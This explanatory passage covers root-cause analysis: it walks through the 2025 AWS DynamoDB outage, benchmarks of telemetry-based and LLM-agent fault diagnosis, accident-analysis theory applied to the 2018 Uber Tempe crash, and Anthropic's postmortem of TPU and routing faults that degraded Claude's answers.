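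That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While that Enactor worked through its list of addresses, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every address. The second Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own, just as the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, leaving the address with no machines behind it. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

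This is a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the order in which two processes finish. It had no effect until one Enactor ran late enough. The engineers identified the DNS record as the source within 50 minutes and restored it by 2:25 am.

### Why the repair did not end the outage

Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones. AWS's management software holds a lease on each physical server and must renew it regularly through a check that uses DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. A server without a lease can't host a new virtual machine, so customers saw the message "insufficient capacity" even though the servers were there.

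When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that renewal attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure like that of the overloaded shop database. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected management machines to clear their queues, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

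The next bottleneck was a backlog of network settings. New virtual machines started but had no working connection until their settings arrived. As a result, health checks by AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, alternated between failing and passing. The load balancers kept removing and restoring capacity that was often sound. This extra work slowed the health check system, which triggered the automatic removal of still more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic removal.

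Some clusters of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, were unavailable until 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair. Their credentials had expired, so Redshift's automation tried to replace the underlying machines and got stuck because no new ones would start. Redshift customers in every region also lost one way of logging in for a time, because a defect made the service look up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplies account details sent it invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to ignore that program if it failed to respond, but not if it responded incorrectly, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

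AWS calls the race condition the root cause, and by the but-for test it was one. But an engineer investigating a failed launch at 3 am would have found DynamoDB working and would have needed to fix the queue of leases. AWS therefore plans not only to correct the race condition but also to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove, add a test of lease recovery, and slow incoming work when queues grow long.

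### What a running service records

Engineers who diagnose such an outage rely on telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds. Metrics are measurements over time, such as processor use or the share of requests that fail. Logs are timestamped lines of text that a program writes as it runs. Events are records from the software that starts, places and restarts programs, in this case Kubernetes. Traces record which service called which.

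A distributed trace follows one request through many services. The first service to handle the request gives it a trace identifier and passes this on with every call. Each call also gets its own identifier, and the service that handles the call records a span. The span contains both identifiers, the identifier of the call that caused this one (its parent), the duration and the result. Suppose a customer's order fails, and a search for its trace identifier returns four spans.

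| Span | Parent | Operation | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Website: place order | 900 ms | Error |
| 2 | 1 | Cart: check items | 860 ms | Error |
| 3 | 2 | Stock: look up item | 820 ms | Error |
| 4 | 1 | Website: load recommendations | 30 ms | Success |

The spans come from different machines, whose clocks may disagree, but the parent identifiers are enough to rebuild the path. The website called the cart, and the cart called the stock service. The cart took 860 milliseconds but spent 820 of them waiting for the stock service, so only 40 were its own work. The error and the delay both lead to span 3, so an engineer would look there first.

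If the stock service were unreachable, it would record nothing, so the path would end at the cart, which would look like the source. Traces also leave out work that no current request started. When a customer's launch failed at 3 am in Northern Virginia, the leases had already run out in the background, so a trace of the launch request would probably have contained no call to DynamoDB.

Engineers usually need several kinds of telemetry to trace a failure, because different faults can produce similar metric curves and a program may stop before it writes an error to its log. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused 400 failures in a small online shop and asked experts to mark the key evidence for each. In 62.5% of cases the evidence came from at least two of metrics, logs and traces, and in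 31% from all three. Metrics contributed in 92.8% of cases, logs in 56.2% and traces in 43.0%.

### Ranking parts by how far they deviate

The simplest automatic method compares each metric with its normal behaviour. It takes the value during the incident, subtracts the normal average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the metric usually varies. It then ranks the parts of the system by their results, largest first.

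Suppose the shop's database becomes slightly slower. For each request, the stock service makes 20 database queries, one after another, and the checkout stops waiting for the stock service after 400 milliseconds.

| Metric | Normal average | Standard deviation | During the incident | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: time per query | 10 ms | 2 ms | 18 ms | 4 |
| Stock service: time per request | 220 ms | 10 ms | 380 ms | 16 |
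| Checkout: orders that fail | 1% | 0.2 points | 15% | 70 |

The checkout ranks first by a wide margin, even though the fault is in the database, which ranks last. An extra 8 milliseconds per query adds up to 160 milliseconds over 20 queries, which pushes some requests past the time limit. A metric that rarely moves also gets a high score for a modest change, because its standard deviation is small.

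In the tests by Bi and colleagues, a method of this kind called NSigma ranked the faulty part first in 38.9% of cases, the best result among methods without a language model. It was right in 62% of the 34 cases where a part had run out of processor time or memory, which shows in the part's own metrics. It was right in only 15% of the 33 cases involving errors, outages, wrong configuration and broken network links, because the evidence was mostly in logs, traces and events. NSigma also keeps the sign of the deviation, so it ranks falling metrics at the bottom and would place a service that suddenly receives no requests near the end of the list.

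### Inferring what depends on what

A causal graph is meant to correct the mistake in the shop example. It has an arrow from each metric to those it influences, here from the database to the stock service and from the stock service to the checkout. The program uses data from normal operation to learn how strong each influence is. It might learn that a stock request takes 20 milliseconds plus 20 times the duration of a query. When queries take 18 milliseconds, this predicts 380 milliseconds, exactly the time observed. The slower database therefore fully explains the slow stock service, which in turn explains the failed orders. Nothing in the graph explains why the database slowed down, so it is the suspected origin of the failure.

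Engineers can draw the arrows from known calls between services, but this misses other ways services affect each other, such as slowing each other down when they share a machine. A program can instead infer the arrows from the data. Database times and failed orders rise and fall together, but once the program accounts for the stock service's times, the database times don't improve its predictions of failed orders. The program therefore infers that the database affects the checkout only through the stock service.

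Such inference requires a lot of data. Bi and colleagues report that many of their sources had thousands of metrics with about 15 measurements each from before the fault. A thousand metrics form nearly half a million pairs, and with 15 measurements many unrelated pairs will appear to move together by chance. The three causal methods they tested ranked the faulty part first in 18.9%, 17.8% and 5.9% of cases, all well below NSigma. The last method, RCD, hardly beat a random ranking, which scored 5.5%, and its answers omitted the faulty part in 71 of 89 cases. These methods might do better with weeks of measurements, but engineers may not have them during an incident in a system that changes often.

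### Letting a language model investigate

Since about 2024, researchers have built AI agents that use a language model to read telemetry and identify the faulty part. Most published agents follow a procedure their designers wrote in advance. To test whether these procedures help, Bi and colleagues compared five such agents with three simple harnesses that let the model choose its steps.

The first simple harness calls the model once. A program selects the metrics that changed, along with summaries of the logs, traces and events, and the model answers from these. The second lets the model write database queries against the raw telemetry, in up to 100 calls. The third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which can write and run its own analysis programs for up to an hour.

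The researchers took 90 cases from eight public datasets, which cover nine systems, including several demonstration shops, a bank and a telecoms system. The faulty part was a service in 59 cases, a pod (one running copy of a service) in 20 and a node (a machine that runs pods) in 11. They ran the agents and harnesses on three mid-priced models, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and counted how often the first answer was right.

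| Method | First answer right | Model calls fixed by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2% | None |
| Database queries | 72.8% | None |
| Single call | 65.3% | None |
| FoA | 53.3% | 51% |
| RCAgent | 49.3% | 35% |
| RCA-Agent | 43.3% | 29% |
| NSigma (no language model) | 38.9% | – |
| DecompRCA | 28.5% | 100% |
| mABC | 15.6% | At least 10% |
| RCD (no language model) | 5.9% | – |
| Random ranking | 5.5% | – |

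The simple harnesses scored 65–77%, the purpose-built agents 16–53%, and the methods without a language model 6–39%. Codex did not run on Haiku, which slightly raises its average. The harness with database queries averages about 74% on the two models it shares with Codex. Each simple harness beat each published agent on every model they shared, although the single call's lead of 5.9 points on Luna was not statistically significant.

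### Why fixed procedures might miss the evidence

Bi and colleagues explain the gap with a case from a demonstration shop. A wrong setting disconnected the name "inventory" from the pods that provide that service, so the cart's calls to it failed. Requests reaching the inventory service fell from about 1,450 a minute to none, so it raised no errors of its own. Meanwhile, the cart's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, and its log filled with messages that inventory had refused the connection.

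All three simple harnesses, running on Luna, named the inventory service. In the single call, the model cited a log message that had appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it. The model with database queries found the failing cart, searched the logs for errors, and then confirmed that inventory's requests had stopped. Codex wrote a program that compared every metric before and during the fault, and found the refused connections in the program's output.

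FoA and mABC stopped at the cart. FoA selects from a set of written procedures, and the general one it selected has no step for reading logs. mABC follows calls down from the first alert and examines the calls each service receives, so it can't detect a service that no longer receives any. NSigma ranked inventory's fall in requests 372nd of 373 metrics.

The case makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge. Among the published agents, accuracy did not fall as the share of fixed calls rose, and FoA, which fixes about half of its calls, was the most accurate. On the 12 cases from the same dataset as the inventory case, FoA did slightly better than Codex (72.2% against 66.7%), although with Luna it used the procedure without logs in ten of them. The difference is less than one case, but if the explanation were right, FoA should do worst there. The single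 call also fits the explanation poorly, because a program decides everything the model reads. Its strength may be that the program includes some of every kind of telemetry available.

The comparison also put some agents at a disadvantage. FoA was designed for alerts that state the type of fault, but Bi and colleagues withheld this because it would have revealed too much of the answer. They had to rebuild three of the five agents from published descriptions. In DecompRCA, the program gives the model a shortlist of up to 15 candidates, and the faulty part was on it in only 57.8% of cases, so no model could have scored higher than that. A direct test of the fixed steps' effect would remove them from one agent, change nothing else and measure the accuracy again.

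Using a stronger model improved accuracy more than longer reasoning did. Switching from Luna to GPT-6.1 Sol raised the accuracy of Codex and the query harness by 14 to 18 points, while a higher reasoning setting on the same model added 2 to 4. Sol was also more consistent. Over three runs of every case, Luna's results varied between runs on about a third of the cases, and its accuracy with Codex ranged from 62% to 76%. Sol's results varied on only 7–8% of cases. Many earlier comparisons between agents used one run each, and with a weak model, a single run could rank the worse agent higher.

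### Cases that nobody could solve

Before testing anything, Bi and colleagues examined 542 of the 2,359 cases in the eight datasets and rejected 194, or 36%. In 69 cases, the supposedly normal period before the fault was not normal or another fault was close by. In 56, neither an automatic check nor a language model found any sign of the fault in the telemetry. Another 38 had incomplete data, and in 37 the recording ended too soon after the fault began. Smaller groups had several faults at once, no data on the faulty part, or contradictory labels. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

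Earlier researchers who used these datasets probably scored their methods on some of the same defective cases. If the telemetry contains no trace of a fault, a method can find the right answer only by luck or a shortcut, so a wrong answer is no evidence against it. An abnormal "normal" period puts NSigma at a particular disadvantage, because NSigma measures everything against that period. The datasets also contain shortcuts. The RCAEval dataset, for example, injects faults into only five services per system, so guessing among those five is right 20% of the time. Published scores on these datasets could therefore be too low or too high. Bi and colleagues did not recalculate any of these scores, and nothing suggests that the 542 were a random sample, so the 36% may not hold for the rest.

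The screening may also have favoured language models. A case with subtle evidence was more likely to be kept if a language model could find that evidence, and the models being tested would then tend to find it too.

### Right answers without the evidence

An engineer who has to decide what to change may need more than a correct name. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the investigation as well as the answer in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They caused 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration systems, a shop with 11 services and a train-booking site with 41. For each fault, they saved the replies that 12 diagnostic tools would give, so that every model could investigate the same incident.

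They also listed the facts that an investigator needs to establish, allowing for different ways to establish them. In one case, the shop's currency service received no traffic because its routing rule specified a label that its pods didn't have. To complete the investigation, the investigator has to show that the service has no pods behind it, then find both the rule and the pods' actual labels, either separately or in a single configuration file.

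GPT-5, released in August 2025, named the right part and type of fault in 68% of cases on both systems, but it collected all the necessary evidence in only 39% of cases on the shop and 40% on the booking site. In 33.1% of cases on the shop and 29.4% on the booking site, it gave the right answer without the evidence to confirm it. These cases make up nearly half of its right answers. In one case, the product catalogue's response times had risen from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. A model correctly attributed this to an artificial delay in the catalogue's code, but it had never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

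Wang and colleagues checked 100 such runs from three models. In 5% of them, the model had found valid evidence that the list left out. In 73%, it had stopped at an informative log message or event without looking for the setting or resource behind it. In the other 22%, the evidence was still compatible with other faults and the model had guessed. A guess from a familiar error message will often be right in a test where each type of fault appears many times, but it is riskier in a live system, where somebody may change a working setting because of a wrong guess.

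The harness affected the evidence more than the answers. On the booking site, GLM-5.1 in a basic loop of tool calls gave the right answer in 55% of cases and complete evidence in 38%. In Codex, the same model gave the right answer in 67% and complete evidence in 81%. Written procedures had mixed effects, even as optional guidance. On the shop, they raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 76% to 82% but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's from 70% to 63%.

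Some wrong diagnoses came from evidence that the model had created itself. In one kind of error, a model tested a connection on the wrong port, was refused, and treated the refusal as a symptom of the incident. In other cases, a model took missing evidence, such as the absence of logs from a dead service, as a sign that nothing was wrong. GPT-5 and several other models solved none of the hardest faults in the booking site, which were slowdowns where every service still appeared healthy.

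Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Fault Localization*, which examined how agents' investigations go wrong across 5,000 runs of nine agent designs. Even when an agent named the right service, it often did a poor job of tracing how the failure led from there to the symptom. Unsuccessful agents drifted to unrelated services, repeated shallow queries, or retrieved the decisive evidence and did not use it. Adding checks against these habits raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points, depending on the agent and the model. Lu and colleagues also cite the benchmark OpenRCA 2.0, where agents found a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path to it only 61.5% of the time.

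### One fault at a time

Nearly all of these tests use faults that researchers injected one at a time, so they know the right answer, but the cases are simpler than many real outages. Bi and colleagues excluded 20 cases because they contained several faults, and only three of their final 90 have two causes. Wang and colleagues leave simultaneous faults and delayed effects to future work.

Fault injection also favors faults that are easy to see. Wang and colleagues drew up 800 faults and discarded 46 that produced no stable, diagnosable symptoms. Kubernetes can mask an injected fault, for example by starting a pod on another machine when the first machine refuses it. Leaving these faults out is reasonable in a test of diagnosis, but engineers also have to find masked faults in live systems.

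The AWS outage would fit badly into any of these benchmarks. At midnight the cause was the DNS record, at 3 am it was the queue of leases, and at 7 am it was a combination of late network settings and health checks that gave wrong results because of them. A benchmark with one label per case would mark two of these three correct answers wrong.

Reports of real incidents are available, but scoring answers against them is hard. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Tran and colleagues gave eight language models the title and a summary of each incident, without the telemetry, and scored the models' explanations by how similar their text was to the engineers' own. On the measure meant to capture similar meaning, all eight models scored between 77 and 82 out of 100 on all five systems, so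 the measure barely separates the best model from the worst. Tran and colleagues warn that an explanation can score well and still name the wrong cause. For example, an explanation that blamed the October outage on a bad plan from AWS's Planner would share many words with AWS's summary, although the fault was in how the Enactors applied and deleted the plans.

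## Accidents with several contributing causes

AWS named a single root cause for its outage, but investigators of crashes, explosions and hospital deaths have disagreed for decades about whether accidents have root causes.

### The case against a single root cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties make some systems prone to accidents. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The parts are also tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. The AWS outage showed some of both properties, for example when failed health checks made load balancers remove healthy machines. In such a system, small faults will sooner or later combine. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) summarises Perrow's theory as the view that accidents are "unwanted but inevitable".

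Richard Cook, a physician, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Hazardous systems have many defences, such as backup equipment, training and rules, so a single fault rarely gets past all of them. An accident needs several faults together, each necessary but not sufficient alone. They are all causes by the but-for test, which gives no reason to call one of them the root. Cook adds that every complex system runs with a changing mixture of such faults. The same combination is unlikely to recur, so a remedy aimed only at the last event before the accident does little good.

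Some accidents happen only when several defences fail, but others have more than one cause that would have been enough by itself. The shop's database and its standing instructions both contained the old refund limit. Either error alone was enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one would not have prevented it.

Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies Cook's argument to software operations. It suggests that engineers still prefer a single cause because they are uncomfortable with failure, want the investigation to end, and find a complicated failure hard to keep in their heads.

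Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can happen even when no part is broken. She treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a program, a driver, a manager or a regulator, acts on a process and receives information about it. Control is inadequate if the controller takes the wrong action, acts too late, or relies on an outdated picture of the process. A fault tree that lists only broken parts would miss an accident caused this way. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, warns of "root cause seduction", in which naming one cause gives investigators an illusion of control. They usually choose an operator's error or a technical failure, fix that, and later have the same accident.

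### How CAST works

Leveson's method of accident analysis is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Investigators begin by identifying the loss and the hazard, which is the dangerous state that led to it. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what was supposed to prevent that state, from the machine up to the regulator. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had and, if people were involved, why the action seemed right to them at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as two controllers that each depend on the other to catch a mistake, and recommend changes.

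The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) collected most of the facts that CAST requires when it investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a marked crossing. A human operator was behind the wheel.

### The last six seconds

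The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
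| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, and in any case it never classified her as a pedestrian.

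At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and only emergency braking remained. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

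### What each controller had to go on

The hazard was a test car getting so close to a person that it could no longer avoid hitting them. The driving system controlled the car, the operator supervised the driving system, and Uber's managers supervised the operator. Arizona and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, could set conditions for testing.

The driving system reported no failure of any sensor or program, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect in the car. The software worked as designed, so the next step is to examine why its engineers designed it that way. They introduced the delay because they worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason. They had reason to worry, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not link these crashes to false alarms. The delay made sense if an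 attentive operator was ready to brake.

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. This omission is harder to defend because the company had the relevant information. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's training course included them.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Disabling the Volvo's emergency braking solved both problems but removed a backup.

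The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down again about six seconds before the impact. Uber's rules prohibited phone use, and her training had covered them. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the car usually drove well without her. The NTSB calls the resulting inattention "automation complacency" and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Uber had given her a performance award a few months before the crash, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone there had ever checked video of her at work.

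Her managers had removed the second person from each car in autumn 2017. That person used to record unusual events on a laptop, but a new tablet made the job simple enough for the driver to do. The change let Uber run more test cars, but it also removed someone who might have seen Herzberg or noticed the phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had no separate safety department, so its head of operations was also responsible for safety.

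Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, and NHTSA had published only voluntary guidance. Traditionally, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. In a test car, the software does much of the driver's work, so it was unclear whether NHTSA or the state should check the software.

These accounts show a weakness only when they are read together. The engineers' design depended on an attentive operator, but the operator behaved as though the software could manage without her. The Volvo's own automatic braking might have protected Herzberg when both assumptions were wrong, but it was off.

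### Hindsight

Investigators using CAST ask why an action seemed right at the time, because knowing the outcome makes this hard to judge. Cook calls this effect hindsight bias and considers it the main obstacle to investigating accidents. After an accident, the signs that pointed to it stand out, so it seems that people should have noticed them, even though those signs were mixed with many others at the time.

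Before the March 2018 crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. A manager reading that list would have had little reason to expect the crash, but Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called it "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report.

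One way to guard against hindsight bias is to ask whether anyone had the information before the accident. It was already known that pedestrians cross roads away from crossings, so criticism of Uber on this point doesn't depend on knowing what happened to Herzberg. Uber also knew that operators used their phones, because it caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. But nobody could have predicted that the software would change its classification so many times in the few seconds before the crash.

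### A different cause at each stopping point

An investigator could stop at any of several points in this account and name a cause. Each cause suggests a remedy, and for some remedies there is evidence of whether they would have saved Herzberg.

| Cause | Remedy | Would it have prevented this crash? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was watching her phone | Discipline or retrain operators | Probably, if it had made her attentive |
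| The software delayed braking | Remove the delay | Probably not by itself |
| The software discarded her earlier positions and did not expect her to cross | Keep the positions and allow for such crossings | Yes, in Uber's simulation of later software, which also had other changes |
| Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking | Change the radar frequency and keep the braking on | In 17 of 20 simulated versions of the crash |
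| Managers removed the second operator and rarely checked the cameras | Restore the second operator and monitor attention live | Unknown |
| Arizona and NHTSA did not review testing plans | Require an application and evaluate it | Unknown |
| A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path | Replace it with rocks | Unknown |

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In the three versions where the car still hit her, it was travelling at less than 10 mph. The city of Tempe replaced the bricks, but the investigators could not establish how Herzberg had reached the central reservation.

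Removing the braking delay alone would have changed little, although it seems the most obvious fault. When the delay began, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. If Uber had removed that rule as well, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. According to the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 19.3 metres per second when the delay began. The software allowed deceleration to grow by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car would have lost 2.5*t*² metres per second after *t* seconds. It would have reached her after about 1.23 seconds, having lost 3.8 metres per second. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. By the same rough calculation, with the same maximum braking, this would have lowered the impact speed to about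 23 mph, but the software had to recognise the danger earlier to avoid the collision.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes an incident involving the company's AI agents to failures of both alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and security, and proposes separate remedies for each.

### Choosing where to stop

The obvious reply to Cook is that investigators have limited time, so every investigation has to stop somewhere, even if the causes have no natural end. Uber removed the second operator partly because it wanted to run more test cars, and an investigator could go on to ask why it wanted more cars, what its competitors were doing and who was funding them. In the oil and gas industry, the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) reports that regulators want analyses to uncover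 underlying causes, but also advises companies to decide which incidents deserve an investigation at all.

Faults that pass the but-for test are not all equally useful to know about, and we can rank them by how far somebody can change them. Darkness may have contributed to Herzberg's death, but cars have to be safe at night. The operator's inattention was also a cause, but instructions and discipline were not enough to change it. Uber had already ordered operators to watch the road, and it had retrained nine of the 18 it caught using phones and dismissed the other nine, but this did not prevent the next case. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, which relies less on the operator's willpower.

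The NTSB seems to have ranked the causes one way to name the probable cause and another way to choose remedies. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lack of supervision as contributing factors. But it addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. This approach is sensible, but readers who see only the probable cause could easily conclude that the remedy is to find better operators.

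Such a ranking depends on who makes it, because Uber could change its software but not Arizona's rules, and Arizona could do the reverse. The easiest change is also not always the most valuable. Programming the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere helps with one type of mistake, while a second operator may catch mistakes that no engineer has anticipated.

Remedies can also create new problems. Cook warns that they tend to make a system more complex and its parts more dependent on each other. After the crash, Uber and Volvo made it possible to keep both braking systems on, with rules for which one takes priority in which circumstances. This was almost certainly an improvement, but the rules can have faults of their own.

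Causes far from the accident are the hardest to test. Volvo could simulate its brakes, but nobody can test what would have happened with a stricter regulator in 2017. The NTSB attributes much of what went wrong to Uber's "inadequate safety culture", and cites the company's failure to carry out its own drug tests as one piece of evidence. It also found that drugs played no part in the operator's behaviour, so the missing tests may well be a sign of a careless company, but they did not cause this crash. According to the MIT slides, flawed management decisions are present in almost every accident. If so, finding one after a crash is weak evidence that it caused the crash, since an investigator might find similar decisions at companies that have had no accident.

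### Whether analysts agree

Two investigators could follow the same method and still reach different conclusions if they stop at different points. Researchers have mostly compared methods rather than the people who use them. In the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), the human factors specialist Neville Stanton applied eight methods, including CAST, to the Tempe crash. He recommended an AcciMap, a diagram of the events, decisions and actions that led to an accident, together with an Actor Map of the people and organisations involved. His recommendation was an expert's judgement of which methods suit road collisions, so it doesn't show how often different analysts would draw the same diagram.

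In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon used the two diagrams to shift attention from the operator and Herzberg to wider influences that they consider necessary for the collision. The NTSB had listed many of those influences but put the operator first. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, though emphasis can affect who has to change.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, measured whether analysts who repeat an analysis get the same result. They found no statistically significant or practically meaningful difference between AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, which gives no reason to prefer one of the three for its consistency. This does not show that the methods are consistent, since all three could be equally inconsistent. Even analysts who stop tracing causes at the same point each time they repeat an analysis may disagree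 with one another about where to stop. To measure that disagreement, researchers would have to give several analysts the same evidence, have them work separately, and compare the causes they name and the remedies they recommend.

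## Faults in the hardware and software that run an AI model

An AI model's answers can get worse because of a fault in the machines that run it or in the programs around it, though users often suspect that the developer has changed the model. Anthropic investigated two waves of complaints about poor answers from its Claude models, in 2025 and 2026. It traced each wave to three separate causes, none of them in the models' weights.

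### Three faults in one month

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. They became more frequent, and in late August the company began an investigation that found three overlapping faults.

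The first fault appeared on 5 August, when the software that assigns requests to servers began misrouting some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens, which Anthropic was preparing to offer. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

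The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too. Some people had persistent trouble while others had none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never rose above 0.18%.

On 25 August, engineers introduced a second fault by misconfiguring the TPU servers. The code that generates text occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers reversed that change on 2 September. The third fault, in a compiler, took effect at almost the same time as the second.

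By the end of August, users' experiences depended on the model, platform and server they were using, and no single cause would have explained all the complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because it was routine. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures directly.

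### How a workaround hid a compiler fault

When the code around Claude draws the next token at random, it leaves out the least likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the code should always choose the most likely token. In December 2024, engineers found that this token was sometimes missing on TPUs when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround.

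The token vanished because different steps used different precision. The model's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler ran some operations at 32 bits to save time. Suppose the likeliest token has a probability of 0.4010 at 32 bits. The nearest 16-bit number in this format is about 0.4004. If one operation sets the cut-off at 0.4010 and another compares the rounded value with it, the token falls below the cut-off and disappears.

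In late August 2025, engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the operation that finds the most likely tokens. This operation was approximate to save time. One way to approximate is to divide the tokens into groups, keep the most likely token in each group and choose from those. This can lose a fairly likely token that shares a group with a more likely one, but it should never lose the most likely token overall. On TPUs, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

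Dropping the most likely token can do a lot of harm. Suppose the shop's assistant gives "30" a probability of 95%, "60" a probability of 3% and everything else 2%. If the code drops "30", the chance of "60" rises to 60%, although the model's calculation was right.

The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic does not say why, but this kind of compiler can merge and rearrange neighbouring operations. Adding an instruction to record an intermediate value changes the program, so the compiler may translate the faulty operation differently. An engineer who turned on the tools to examine the failure could therefore make it disappear.

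Bisection over Anthropic's own changes would have identified the August rewrite, which started the failures, although the compiler fault was older. The engineers reversed the rewrite for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the rewrite there too. They then switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

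### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

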